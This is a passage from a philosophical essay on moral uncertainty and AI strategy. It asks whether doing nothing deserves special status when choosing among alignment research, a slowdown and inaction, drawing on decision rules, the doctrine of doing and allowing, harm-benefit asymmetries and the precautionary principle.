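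His procedure has these steps.

1. Give each view a weight, and choose some way of combining views, such as a weighted average of how strongly each one favours an option.
2. For two options, find every set of views that, taken together, favours one of them over the other.
3. Keep only the sets that one can't enlarge without the comparison becoming indeterminate.
4. If all the remaining sets favour the same option, that option beats the other.
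5. With three or more options, forbid any option x for which there is a y that beats both x and everything x beats. The extra condition is necessary because a can beat b, b beat c, and c beat a, so that forbidding every beaten option could leave nothing to choose.
6. Where the margins are comparable, rank the surviving options by adding up how much each one wins or loses by against the others. Otherwise, permit them all.

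In the puppy case, the undecided view drops out, and a view such as "follow your conscience" settles the matter.

Bracketing changes little in the running example as it stands. It removes views on which the actor can't tell which option is better, but each of the three views gives research a definite score. If the scores share a scale, the actor can combine all three views, and research wins by 11 to 0. If they don't, the total and present-people views form one set in favour of research, and the suffering-focused view forms another in favour of doing nothing. The options then stay incomparable, because bracketing doesn't settle disagreements between views that each give a definite answer.

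Suppose instead that the far future is so uncertain that research and the slowdown could each be very good or very bad on the total and suffering-focused views, and that combining the two views doesn't help. Then only the present-people view can rank the options. On that view, research scores 3 and the slowdown −1, so research beats doing nothing, and doing nothing beats the slowdown. If only the suffering-focused view could rank them, with its old scores, the slowdown would come first and research last. Doing nothing comes second in both cases, so whether it beats a given intervention depends on which view can still rank the options.

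DiGiovanni tentatively thinks the method favours near-term causes, though he says the opposite conclusion wouldn't be obviously unreasonable. Someone choosing a career might do a great deal of near-term good outside AI safety, so the method at least permits her to stay out of the field. But he allows for exceptions. If a friend on an AI lab's safety team urgently needs strategic advice, thinking about it sacrifices little on any other view, and he believes the method would require giving the advice that the far-future views recommend. On his account, inaction is easier to justify when intervening would use up resources that could do clear good elsewhere.

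The method has an unsolved problem: its verdicts can depend on how views are divided. In a case that DiGiovanni credits to Kuutti Lappalainen, an engineer called Elena discovers a dangerous design flaw and can either leak it to the press or report it internally. She puts 60% of her weight on a slightly partial consequentialism and 40% on virtue ethics, and both actions come out permissible. If she divides each of these into two narrower views, with the same total weights, only one action is permissible, even though she hasn't changed her mind about anything. She could require a verdict to hold on every reasonable way of dividing the views, but then the method would leave her undecided more often.

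Impartial Partially makes a different objection. DiGiovanni sets an undecided view aside because he thinks it gives no reason to object to either option. But his method works top-down, so a view that is undecided by itself can still count if combining it with others gives a determinate comparison. The essay argues that, by his own reasoning, he should drop each undecided view at the start and combine only those that remain, as in bottom-up bracketing.

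The essay shared second prize in an Effective Altruism Forum competition for critiques of cluelessness, which drew 76 entries. According to Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, Elliott Thornley won first prize for an essay about the effect of adding third actions and mixed actions. The judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, have all argued that cluelessness is a serious problem. They saw promise in the winning approaches but said they had not significantly changed their minds.

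### Rules that pick a winner

An actor who wants a definite answer can use a rule that does more than eliminate options. The table shows what three such rules choose in the running example, with maximality for comparison. Some need a baseline, and some need a common scale, on which a point under one moral view is worth the same as a point under another.

| Rule | Baseline needed? | Common scale needed? | Choice among the three options | Choice if she can split the budget |
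|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | No | No | Any of them | Any split between research and slowdown, with nothing held back |
| Best worst-case gain over doing nothing | Yes | Yes | Doing nothing | 29% research, 71% slowdown |
| Minimax regret | No | Yes | Research | 57% research, 43% slowdown |
| Nash bargaining, starting from doing nothing | Yes | No | Doing nothing | 29% research, 71% slowdown |

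Under the worst-case rule, the actor finds each option's worst gain over the baseline on any view, and picks the option whose worst gain is highest. If doing nothing is the baseline, research has a worst gain of −2 and the slowdown −1, so doing nothing wins with 0. If the slowdown is the baseline, research has a worst gain of −3 and doing nothing −8, so the slowdown wins. The baseline always wins unless another option is better on every view. The rule has the same bias as the strict test, and someone could easily adopt it thinking she was merely being cautious.

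Minimax regret avoids the baseline by comparing each option with the best one available on each moral view. An option's regret on a view is the gap between their scores, and the actor picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. In the example, the best scores on the three views are 10, 1 and 3. The regrets are 10, 1 and 3 for doing nothing; 0, 3 and 0 for research; and 2, 0 and 4 for the slowdown. The largest regrets are 10, 3 and 4, so the actor picks research. Moving a view's zero point doesn't change the regrets, because it shifts every option's score on that view equally.

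The scale does make a difference. Multiplying every score on the suffering-focused view by 20 and every score on the present-people view by 10 changes no ranking within any view. But the largest regrets become 30 for doing nothing, 60 for research and 40 for the slowdown, so the rule now favours doing nothing. An actor with a principled exchange rate between moral views could use this rule, but then she could also add up the scores.

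Minimax regret also depends on which options are available. Suppose we add a fourth option at (−20, 5, −5), which does a lot for the suffering-focused view and is terrible on the other two. The largest regret for research rises to 7 while the slowdown's stays at 4, so the actor switches from research to the slowdown because of an option she would never choose. If she can split her budget, the best mixture under this rule is worth about −0.7 on the suffering-focused view. The rule treats inaction fairly by giving up the guarantee that people wanted from a robustness test.

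Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt take the opposite course in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2019). They model the actor's decision as a negotiation between parts of herself, each committed to a different moral theory. Their model uses a solution from the mathematician John Nash. If the three views are equally credible, the actor picks the option with the largest value of

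(V_1(x) − d_1) × (V_2(x) − d_2) × (V_3(x) − d_3),

among the options that leave no party worse off than d. With unequal credences, each factor gets an exponent equal to the credence in that view. Changing the units of one view multiplies every option's product by the same number and leaves the order alone, so the model needs no exchange rate.

Bargaining does need a disagreement point, d, which is what each party gets if the talks fail. If the actor does nothing whenever the parties within her can't agree, d is inaction, and inaction is again the default. Research and the slowdown each leave some party worse off than d, so unless she can split her budget, the talks fail and she does nothing.

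The parties could have a different disagreement point. Suppose that if talks fail, each view gets a one-in-three chance of deciding alone. Two of the views favour research and one favours the slowdown, so the disagreement point is a lottery worth (9.3, −1, 1.7) on average. No option or mixture improves on that for all three parties, so the actor ends up with the lottery, in which she never does nothing. In a real negotiation, there is a fact about what happens when talks fail, but a person bargaining among her own moral views has no such fact to rely on and must choose the default first. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that it is better to maximise the weighted average across moral theories, which again requires an exchange rate.

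### Wanting to make a difference oneself

Measuring every option against inaction may appeal partly because people want to make the world better themselves, a wish that is close to benevolence but not the same. In *On the Desire to Make a Difference* (2024), Greaves, MacAskill, Mogensen and Teruji Thomas distinguish this wish from wanting the world to be better. The two wishes lead to the same choices for someone who maximises expected value, because subtracting the expected value of inaction from that of every option doesn't change their ranking. They can lead to different choices for someone who is risk-averse.

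Suppose a coin flip settles how the AI race goes. If the actor stays out, the world is worth 0 on heads and 100 on tails. If she intervenes, it is worth 101 on heads and 1 on tails. Intervening therefore replaces an even chance of 0 or 100 with an even chance of 1 or 101, so anyone who cares only about how the world turns out should want her to intervene. But the difference she makes is +101 on heads and −99 on tails. If she is averse enough to making a large negative difference, she will stay out, even though intervening gives the world better prospects.

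Greaves and her co-authors also show that this kind of caution can be collectively self-defeating. Imagine a thousand funders, each with an independent project that has an even chance of gaining 3 or losing 2. A funder who minds her own possible loss enough will decline. If they all decline, they give up an expected gain of 500, and with a thousand independent projects an overall loss would have been almost impossible. (Projects on AI risk are less independent than this. If many funders back the same mistaken idea, they all lose together, and some of the caution is then justified.)

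The strict robustness test involves the same subtraction. The actor works out the difference she would make and refuses to let it be negative, though here it could be negative because of a moral view she might have neglected rather than bad luck. St. Jules sees the resemblance in his own preference for portfolios that are better than doing nothing on every view. He describes this preference as closer to ambiguity aversion than to risk aversion, but says that it similarly puts the agent at the centre, and he cites a claim that risk aversion of this kind is incompatible with impartiality. He adds that his preference seems non-consequentialist, because it treats one option differently from all the others, and consequentialists usually see no fundamental difference between acts and omissions. To keep inaction as the baseline, a defender will probably have to argue that acts and omissions do differ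 fundamentally.

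## The defence from the act/omission distinction

Many people think the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing equal harm, a view philosophers call the doctrine of doing and allowing. For example, holding someone's head under water seems worse than failing to throw a drowning person a lifebelt, although someone dies either way. A defender of the strict robustness test can use the doctrine to explain why the test exempts inaction. An actor who stays out of the AI race at worst allows other people to cause a catastrophe. If she intervenes and it goes wrong, she may be the one who did the harm, so intervening needs a stronger justification.

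In a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot, which MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, call Rescue, you are driving a jeep along a narrow path to save five people from the incoming tide. Someone is walking on the path and can't get out of your way in time, and no other route is quick enough. Most people think it would be wrong to drive over her, even though five people will die if you stop. The doctrine explains why: you would kill the one, but you would only let the five die. (Shelly Kagan points out that driving on also benefits the five, so a full explanation needs the harm-benefit asymmetry as well, the claim that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to confer equal benefits.)

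The doctrine doesn't make letting people die acceptable. If the path were clear, you would have to drive on.

James Rachels thought the distinction had no moral weight of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes his pair of cases. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Jones seems no better than Smith. Warren Quinn replied that the distinction is about what it takes to justify an act, and that two unjustified acts can be equally bad even if one would have been harder to justify. For example, the police need less justification to enter your home than a neighbour does, but an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse. Quinn's version suits AI strategy because the actor wants to know what she may do, not how much blame she would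 deserve.

### Why staying still can kill

Careful authors avoid describing the distinction as one between acts and omissions, though people often do. In Jonathan Bennett's Earthquake case, an earthquake knocks you over and you land on someone's chest. If you stay where you are, she will suffocate. You would have omitted to move, yet MacAskill and Mogensen find it implausible that you would merely have allowed her to die. Staying still would be wrong even if it somehow saved five other people, just as it is wrong to drive on in Rescue.

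A person can also allow harm by acting. Bennett gives the example of a benefactor who phones her lawyer to cancel a payment that would have fed a starving child. Although she acts by making the call, she seems to be refusing to help the child. These classifications are open to dispute, and staying still doesn't always count as doing harm. In another well-known case, Henry lies still in a sealed room while dust settles on an electric circuit and sets off an explosion that kills Bill. Most people would say that Henry let Bill die. MacAskill and Mogensen admit they aren't sure exactly what makes Earthquake different.

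So a defender of inaction can't rely on the fact that an actor isn't doing anything new, because the actor may already be harming someone by carrying on as before.

### Three accounts of the distinction

Woollard (2024), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing*, asks how anyone could tell whether the distinction matters morally without first knowing what it is. Foot defines it by the agent's role in the sequence of events that leads to the harm. An agent does harm if she starts the sequence, or keeps it going when it would otherwise have stopped. She allows harm if she removes a barrier that would have stopped the sequence, or fails to stop it herself.

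Quinn thinks an agent does harm if her most direct contribution to it is an action, and allows harm if that contribution is a failure to act. An object's action also counts as her contribution if she lets it happen because it serves her purposes. Suppose a passenger could stop his train before it hits someone on the track, but lets it run because he wants to reach his destination. Quinn thinks the passenger kills that person, because the train's action counts as his contribution.

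Fiona Woollard returns to Foot's sequences and asks whether a fact about the agent's behaviour is part of the sequence or only a condition for it. A push is normally part of the sequence, while the fact that nobody caught the victim is normally a condition. But if the agent removes a barrier that belongs to the victim, the barrier's absence counts as part of the sequence, and the agent does harm. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a 2015 review of her book, objects that her account seems unable to cover some clear cases of doing harm.

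All three philosophers base the moral difference on rights. Quinn argues that if others could injure you whenever they stood to gain more than you stood to lose, your body would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder objects that this shows only that some rights must take priority, not why those should be rights against harm. One could equally well give priority to rights over the upper half of the body. Woollard answers that for our bodies and belongings to be ours, we need protection both from harm by others and from constant demands to use them for other people's benefit. That requires constraints on doing harm and permission, within limits, to allow it.

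Foot and Quinn developed their accounts using cases about rescuers, drivers and trains. Applying these accounts to an AI race is an inference, and it gives different results for a funder, a developer and a government.

### A funder who declines and a developer who carries on

Suppose a foundation declines to fund alignment research, and an AI system later causes a catastrophe that the research would have prevented. On Foot's account, the foundation failed to stop a sequence of events that others had started. On Quinn's, its most direct contribution was a failure to act. On both accounts the foundation allowed the catastrophe, so the defence applies to it fairly well.

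The foundation might also cancel a grant it is already paying. Jeff McMahan's conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out, cover cases like this. Someone who withdraws a protection merely allows the harm if she provided the protection herself and it either still needs her support or has not yet started to work. A foundation that stops paying a safety team would therefore usually be merely allowing harm. If it had instead endowed an independent auditor of AI systems and later used its influence to shut the auditor down, it would be doing harm by McMahan's conditions, because the protection already worked and no longer needed its support.

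Making a grant could also do harm. If the research leads to an AI with almost the right goals, and that AI creates a great deal of suffering, the foundation may have helped to start the sequence that led to it. The doctrine then gives the foundation a stronger reason to decline the grant than any it gives for making it, which is what the defender wants.

A developer is in a very different position. A company that trains and releases a system that kills people has started the sequence itself, so it has not merely allowed the deaths, even if it was only carrying on as before. A company that could stop a dangerous training run but lets it continue, because the run serves the company's aims, closely resembles Quinn's passenger. In *Doing, Allowing, and the State*, Hosein describes a driver who has accidentally mounted the pavement and is heading for a pedestrian. The driver must steer away, and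 the fact that this takes an action doesn't make hitting the pedestrian any more acceptable. For a developer whose training endangers people, the doctrine may well be a reason to stop.

The strength of that reason depends on how likely the training is to hurt anyone. It is also unclear how much of what an AI system does counts as something its maker has done. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Woollard has argued that the answer for designers and users of machines depends partly on norms and conventions that do not exist yet.

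A developer's duties after releasing a system are even less clear. In one case from the literature, someone put poison in a teapot this morning and can still warn the person who will drink from it this afternoon. If she must choose between giving the warning and saving five strangers from drowning, it seems she must give the warning, so her silence would be worse than merely allowing a death. But it also seems she may not drive over an innocent person to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea. By analogy, a company that learns its released model is dangerous would have an unusually strong duty to warn people or withdraw the model, but it would not be permitted to seriously harm bystanders to do so.

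### "Someone else will build it"

Developers sometimes say that a competitor would build the same system anyway. If that meant they were allowing harm rather than doing it, the act/omission distinction would have little force in an AI race, because nearly every participant could say the same.

MacAskill and Mogensen's Arms Trader case suggests otherwise. You can sell weapons to a dictator who will use them to murder civilians. If you refuse, he will buy the same weapons from a less scrupulous competitor, so your refusal saves nobody. Intuitively, you should still refuse, and the doctrine can explain this because selling the weapons would mean taking an active part in the killing.

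In a starker case from Howard-Snyder, Franz, an SS officer, tortures someone to death. If he had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. It would be absurd to say that Franz merely allowed the death.

This is a problem for some theories of the distinction. On Bennett's theory, roughly, an agent does harm only if most of the ways she could have behaved would have avoided it. A developer with several equally capable rivals could then argue that it merely allowed the result, because nearly anything it did would have led to the same dangerous AI. In Howard-Snyder's counterexample, an assassin, Sassan, shoots his victim while a second assassin, Baxter, waits to shoot if Sassan hesitates. Most of the ways Sassan could have behaved would have led to the victim's death, but Sassan plainly killed him. Even if Bennett's theory were right,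 it would hardly help a defender of inaction, because Bennett concluded that the difference between doing and allowing has no moral weight.

The comparison with the arms trader is limited because the trader foresees murder, whereas a developer may think a catastrophe unlikely and be working to prevent one. In Arms Trader, the harm also comes about through someone else's choices. Quinn would exempt harm that is remote from what we do and easier to trace to another person's wrongdoing. MacAskill and Mogensen reject that exemption, and Foot thought that having someone killed seems morally the same as killing them. If they are right, a company that knowingly sells a model to a buyer who will use it for an attack does harm, however many other sellers there are.

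A developer can argue that a competitor would build something more dangerous. This is a better argument than "someone else will build it", because the developer is claiming to prevent a greater harm. The doctrine allows this defence, but only if the harm prevented is much greater than the harm done. In Rescue, saving five lives doesn't justify killing one, so on this view a developer would need to show that its participation prevents several times as much harm as it does.

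MacAskill and Mogensen's Medicine case adds a further difficulty. You can use your only vial of a drug to save one person, or let someone else use it to save five. Clearly you should let the other person save the five. MacAskill and Mogensen conclude that we have no stronger reason to benefit people ourselves than to allow others to benefit them. So if a competitor would deliver the medical benefits of advanced AI just as soon and just as safely, a developer gains little justification from delivering them itself, while the objection to doing harm remains.

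### Whether a government can do nothing

The legal scholars Sunstein and Vermeule (2005), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, argue that the distinction between acts and omissions breaks down when applied to governments. They take a contested finding that each execution in the United States prevents about eighteen murders, and ask what would follow if it were true. Many opponents of the death penalty would say that the state kills the people it executes but only fails to save the murder victims.

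Sunstein and Vermeule imagine two packages of criminal policy. Package A contains prison sentences, rehabilitation and so on, and package B adds the death penalty. A government that keeps package A has still chosen a policy, and on their assumptions it has chosen the one with more deaths. The only meaningful question for a government, they write, is "not whether to act, but what action should be taken". They compare a government that denies this to an absolute monarch who has written the laws on homicide and self-defence but claims a private person's freedom not to get involved when her subjects kill each other.

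Sunstein and Vermeule also consider why the distinction might matter for individuals. People who injure others may have worse characters than people who fail to help, a general duty to help would restrict everyone's liberty, and it might be unworkable for courts to judge the consequences of every omission. They think these reasons lose their force for officials. For example, a minister can't complain that a request to enforce the law against domestic violence infringes her personal liberty.

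Applied to AI, the argument implies that a government that passes no AI law has still made a choice. Its laws on property, contracts and liability already determine who may buy chips, who keeps the profits and what victims can recover after an accident. Leaving those laws alone is one policy for the AI race among others, so it has no claim to be the baseline. This doesn't show that a slowdown would be better. Sunstein and Vermeule say that after rejecting the distinction, one must still compare the results of each policy.

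Hosein replies that they have refuted the wrong distinction. Both packages require the state to act, but under package B it also kills people. More people die under package A than would have died under package B, but that doesn't mean the state kills them. Similarly, you didn't kill the five in Rescue, even though they would have lived if you had driven on.

Sunstein and Vermeule could answer that the state contributes to nearly everything that happens in a society, including its murders. Hosein thinks this proves too much, because churches, banks and sports clubs also affect who meets whom and so who gets killed. If I trip someone at an airport, and she misses her flight and a murderer kills her in the terminal, I haven't killed her. To share responsibility for someone else's crime, one normally has to do something like encourage it or deliberately supply the means.

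Hosein concludes that a government's special duty to protect its citizens does not change the moral balance between killing them and letting them die. A bodyguard who must protect his employer from punches has an equally special duty not to punch her, and taking the job gives him no new permission to injure bystanders. Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, similarly accepts that governments have special duties but denies that these make murders the state failed to deter morally equivalent to executions. *Killing in Good Conscience* warns that Sunstein and Vermeule's logic would also justify other injustices by the state.

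Hosein's reply seems right. A state that kills a prisoner does something to him that it doesn't do to the victim of a murderer it failed to deter. But this helps the defender of inaction only where the government really is standing back. A government that gives AI companies subsidies, electricity and military contracts is supplying the means for harm, much as Sudan's government armed the Janjaweed militia in Hosein's example of complicity. The comparison is imperfect, since most AI companies don't intend to hurt anyone, but such a government still can't describe all the resulting harm as something it merely allowed.

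An enforced slowdown is also hard to classify. Suppose it delays a medical breakthrough, and people die who would otherwise have lived. The government has stopped others from saving them, but has not attacked them itself. Philosophers disagree about cases in which someone removes a safety net that she didn't provide. Under McMahan's conditions, this would be doing harm. Others say that it is only allowing harm, or put it in a third category. Conduct in Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland's third category is harder to justify than allowing harm and easier to justify than doing it. A potential cure is also more like a net somebody might build than one already in place. The doctrine may therefore give some extra weight to the objection to a slowdown from present-people views, but probably less than it gives to the objection against a company whose system kills people.

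### Counting the same reason twice

At most, then, the defence establishes that some moral views give an extra reason against some interventions. Rights-based views usually include that reason, but a total view doesn't, because it treats a death as equally bad whoever caused it.

If a view does include this reason, the reason should affect its ranking of the actor's options. MacAskill and Mogensen use a method from the philosopher Seth Lazar to do this. They rank outcomes by how strongly the agent's moral reasons favour them, and the description of each outcome includes everything that matters morally, such as a broken promise or an intention to harm. Killing one person to save five then ranks below letting the five die. If the agent is unsure what will happen, she weights each outcome by its probability.

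Once a view's ranking includes the doctrine, using the doctrine again to justify the baseline may count it twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rights-based view treats one death the actor causes as equal to ten deaths she allows. An intervention that kills one person and prevents twelve deaths then scores

12 − (10 × 1) = +2

compared with doing nothing. The view has given the actor's own killing its full weight and still favours intervening. Now suppose that a suffering-focused view, which doesn't care who does the harm, scores the same intervention at −2 because of its long-run effects. The strict test rejects it. The doctrine can't justify this result, because the only view that accepts the doctrine was in favour.

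If the actor then says that ties between moral views should be settled in favour of inaction because doing harm is worse than allowing it, she counts that consideration twice, since the +2 already includes it. In the crudest version of this mistake, she multiplies the harm by ten again and gets 12 − 100 = −88.

Some rights-based views have no fixed ratio and never allow the actor to kill, whatever the benefit. But Sunstein and Vermeule note that most modern deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, make an exception when enough lives are at stake. A view with no such exception would score the intervention as impermissible, and its veto would also come from its own ranking, not from the baseline.

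The defender can answer by having each view's score measure only how good or bad the outcomes are, and bringing in the doctrine once, through the baseline. This fits Quinn's claim that the doctrine is about justification, since the choice of baseline determines which options need justifying. It also fits Frances Kamm's view that the correct baseline for telling doing from allowing is normally what would happen if the agent didn't intervene.

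This avoids the double counting, but it removes much of what made the rights-based view distinct. It also applies the doctrine at full strength to every other view, however much the actor doubts the doctrine, and it protects inaction more than the doctrine justifies. Suppose a funder uses a grant to hire a scientist away from medical research, and patients wait longer for a drug as a result. The grant may score below zero on a present-people view and so fail the strict test, even though the funder has done nothing to those patients that resembles driving over someone.

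She could instead defend a new principle that, when moral views disagree, it is worse to do what a serious view condemns than to allow it. This avoids double counting, because the principle concerns moral uncertainty and isn't part of any individual view. It has some appeal when an intervention imposes a contested moral view on people by force, which is close to Gaus's reason for making "no law" the default. But Rescue doesn't support it, because nobody in Rescue is unsure whether being run over is bad for the person on the path. It also conflicts with the total view, on which a disaster the actor allows is as bad as one she causes.

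Kamm's baseline would not exempt everyone who wants to carry on as before. For a company training a dangerous system, not intervening means stopping the training. Kamm also makes an exception for cases where the harm would happen anyway, so the company can't clear itself by pointing out that its rivals would have trained the same system.

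## The defence from asymmetric harm principles

The doing/allowing distinction doesn't cover the good that interventions do, so a defender of inaction also has to say how much good makes up for a given harm. According to the harm-benefit asymmetry, the good must be greater than the harm, so an intervention that one moral view counts as harmful needs a larger benefit on another view to justify it.

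### Why Rescue needs a second principle

The argument for the asymmetry comes from Kagan's *The limits of morality* (1989). As MacAskill and Mogensen explain it, the driver in Rescue would be doing something both in saving the five and in killing the one, so we can't use the doing/allowing distinction to compare them. If saving a life counted for as much as taking one, she ought to drive on, so anyone who thinks she must stop also needs the asymmetry. The asymmetry applies only to what people actively do, so someone can accept it and still think that allowing a harm matters no more than allowing an equal benefit.

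Kagan doesn't accept the asymmetry. In his book he argues for consequentialism and claims that no coherent constraint against harming can be defended. He makes his point about Rescue to show what people who want such a constraint are committed to.

A simple way to model the asymmetry is to multiply harms by a fixed weight. Suppose an action benefits some people by 5 and harms others by 2. If harms and benefits count equally, its value is 5 − 2 = +3. If harms count three times as much, its value is

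5 − (3 × 2) = −1,

and the actor should leave it alone, although its consequences are exactly the same as before. With that weight, the benefit would have to be more than 6 to justify a harm of 2.

The weight of 3 is only an illustration, and it is too low to forbid driving on in Rescue, where five lives saved minus three times one life taken still comes to +2. The weight would have to be at least 5. If saving enough lives can ever justify a killing, the weight must also be finite. *Deontology, the paralysis argument, and altruistic longtermism*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, describes a version on which killing one person to save three is wrong but killing one to save billions is permissible, which leaves an enormous range of possible weights.

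Simple addition may also be the wrong model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Kagan has challenged what he calls the Additive Assumption, the idea that an act's moral status is the sum of each factor's separate contribution. If the assumption is false, the same harm could count heavily in one case and lightly in another, depending, for instance, on whether the victim agreed to it. The additive model still helps show what a defender of the strict robustness test would need.

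### From harms to negative scores

The strict test in effect gives negative scores infinite weight, so an asymmetry with a finite weight supports only a weaker test. In the running example, research is worth (10, −2, 3) and the slowdown (8, 1, −1) relative to doing nothing. If the scores share a common scale and negative ones count three times as much as positive ones, research scores 13 − 6 = +7 and the slowdown 9 − 3 = +6, so both beat doing nothing. Doing nothing would beat research only if the weight were above 6.5, and would beat the slowdown only if it were above 9.

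The weighting also makes the ranking depend on where the actor starts, because losses are measured from that point. The table gives the weighted totals for each starting point.

| Baseline | Alignment research | Slowdown | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | +7 | +6 | 0 |
| Slowdown | −3 | 0 | −26 |
| Alignment research | 0 | −15 | −37 |

Whether research or the slowdown ranks first depends on the baseline, but doing nothing ranks last in every row. So with these numbers, a moderate asymmetry favours continuing an intervention that is already under way and does not support inaction.

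The calculation needs an exchange rate between moral views, and it also treats every negative score as a harm, though many are not. Research might score −2 on a suffering-focused view only because it makes a future with more suffering slightly more likely. A defender who uses Rescue has to show that the intervention harms someone, not merely that it scores negatively on one view.

### Shiffrin's priority of harm

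Shiffrin (2012), in *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, offers a different version of the asymmetry. Avoiding, preventing and relieving harm seem to matter more, at least presumptively, than providing benefits of comparable size, and often more than providing larger ones. Shiffrin thinks the standard model misses this. On that model, harming someone makes her worse off and benefiting her makes her better off, so the two are mirror images.

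In Shiffrin's medical cases, a surgeon may often inflict a lesser harm on an unconscious patient to avert a greater one. But without evidence of what the patient wants, the surgeon may not harm her to give her a pure benefit, meaning an improvement that doesn't remove or prevent any harm. Shiffrin thinks a patient harmed for a pure benefit could fairly ask for compensation for the injury, even if she was later glad the surgeon did it, while a patient saved from something worse could not.

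Shiffrin allows that people may pursue some benefits when they could be relieving harm instead, and she doesn't claim that harm always takes precedence. She also describes a weaker version of the principle, under which harming someone to benefit them needs a special justification. The benefit might have to be larger than if the aim were to avert harm, or the benefactor might need a good motive and have to accept liability for any injury.

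Her version can reverse the verdict in the weighted example. Suppose the whole benefit of 5 consists of harm that the action prevents. If harm counts three times as much whether one inflicts it or prevents it, the total is

(3 × 5) − (3 × 2) = +9.

If only part of the benefit is prevented harm, the action still comes out ahead as long as that part is more than 0.5, a tenth of the whole. Kagan's version gives −1 because it counts saving a drowning person as a benefit, at face value. (Shiffrin's priority alone can't explain why the driver in Rescue must stop, since the five deaths are harms too. For that, one would have to add the doing/allowing distinction or a right not to be killed.)

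Work on AI risk mostly aims to prevent harm, so Shiffrin's version generally favours it. AI companies offer both relief from harm, such as a cure for a painful disease, and pure benefits, such as making comfortable people richer. On a total view, much of the value of preventing extinction comes from happy people who would otherwise never exist. But Shiffrin argued in a 1999 article that benefits to people who might never exist don't give us even the same reasons as pure benefits to someone already living. Her version would therefore give much more priority to preventing the deaths in an extinction event than to the trillions of lives that might come later.

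Bradley (2012), in *Asymmetries in Benefiting, Harming and Creating*, rejects the general idea that harms provide stronger reasons than benefits. Suppose an option would give me a lot of what makes life good and slightly less of what makes it bad, leaving me a little better off overall. If bad things count for more, I should turn it down and stay worse off, which he thinks can't be right. In the weighted example, if the benefit of 5 and the harm of 2 both fall on one person, she gains 3 overall, but a rule that weights harms by 3 still forbids the action because it counts the harm as 6. If everyone were offered the same package, the rule would leave everyone worse off than if they had accepted it. Campbell (2026), in *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm*, discusses the related problem that theories based on avoiding harm can require options that are worse than an available alternative.

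A defender could reply that harms and benefits don't lie on a single scale of well-being. Bradley answers that without such a scale, it makes no sense to say that a harm gives a stronger reason than an equal benefit. Giving every harm priority over every benefit wouldn't work either, since preventing a slightly painful injury would then matter more than a great advance in human knowledge. Shiffrin concedes that it is unclear what it means for a harm and a benefit to be comparable in size, but she thinks rough comparisons are enough, such as between minor harms and minor benefits.

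Bradley's objection is strong when one person receives both the harm and the benefit. It is weaker when the harm and the benefit go to different people, or when someone imposes both on a person who never agreed. Bradley sets rights aside in his paper, but suggests that they may explain why we ask permission before injuring someone for her own good. Even a pleasant and painless back massage requires permission, so the reason can't be that the harm outweighs the benefit. An actor who accepts this would do better to defend a right against certain kinds of treatment than a general rule that harms count for more than benefits.

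### Imposing risks without consent

Few people who work on AI think their work is certain to harm anyone. They worry that it might, so a defender needs an asymmetry that also covers actions that only risk harm.

MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a pair of enchanted dice. If you roll below average, you save someone's life, and if you roll average or above, you kill someone. You get a dollar for rolling. They think that anyone who accepts the usual constraints on harming should not roll, because the chance of saving one person doesn't make up for the chance of killing another. Even if the odds were exactly even, giving harms a weight of 3 would make the expected value of rolling 0.5 − (0.5 × 3) = −1 lives, which the dollar wouldn't offset.

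How much risk is too much depends on how bad the outcome could be. In another of their cases, pressing a button gives you a modest benefit and has a tiny chance of killing one person. You are about to press it when you learn that it has the same tiny chance of killing a million. They think you clearly need to reconsider, so no single probability can be the threshold below which a risk stops mattering. A catastrophe from AI could kill far more than a million people, so showing that it is unlikely isn't enough to dismiss it.

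MacAskill and Mogensen argue that a risk can be unacceptable even if everyone can expect to gain from it. They use a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm, in which a community is considering buying an ambulance with an on-board AI and special brakes. When the ambulance is rushing to hospital, the AI makes it impossible to stop for someone in the road if running her over is necessary to save a larger number of passengers. Everyone is equally likely to be a pedestrian and equally likely to need the ambulance, so buying it improves everyone's chances of survival. MacAskill and Mogensen still think it would be wrong for the community to use it.

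One reply is that the AI stands in for a human driver, and the community is trying to get around the rule that would bind her. MacAskill and Mogensen test this by changing the story. In one version, the community prefers this ambulance because it transports patients more efficiently. In another, the law requires every vehicle to drive itself, so nobody thinks of the AI as a substitute for a person. They think neither change makes the purchase acceptable.

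The same reasoning counts against treating a gain in life expectancy as permission to launch a superintelligence. In Bostrom's simple model, launching increases average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. Weighting harms changes this less than one might expect. Success adds 1,360 years to the 40 that people would otherwise have, and failure takes away the 40. If years lost count three times as much as years gained, launching still comes out ahead whenever

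(1 − x) × 1,360 > 3 × 40 × x,

which is true for any x below about 92%. Even with a weight of 100, the limit is about 25%.

A multiplier alone therefore does little to restrain someone who promises a large enough benefit. The stronger objection is that the company would be risking the lives of people who hadn't agreed to it. On this view, launching with a 10% chance of killing everyone would wrong people even if each could expect to live longer as a result, and whether or not the launch turned out well.

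A rule against imposing any risk without consent would forbid driving to work, so a sensible version must either cover only grave risks or accept some form of public authorisation in place of each person's consent. But no government can speak for the rest of the world. Supporters of faster progress can also object that people who are dying now haven't agreed to wait for better medicine. The usual answer is that withholding a possible cure differs from exposing someone to a new danger, but this again depends on the doing/allowing distinction.

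### The precautionary principle

Governments already apply a policy version of this idea, the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration, an international agreement on the environment and development, contains a mild form. It states that countries should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A 1998 statement by scientists, officials and activists meeting at Wingspread in Wisconsin is stronger. It calls for precautions even when the science hasn't fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

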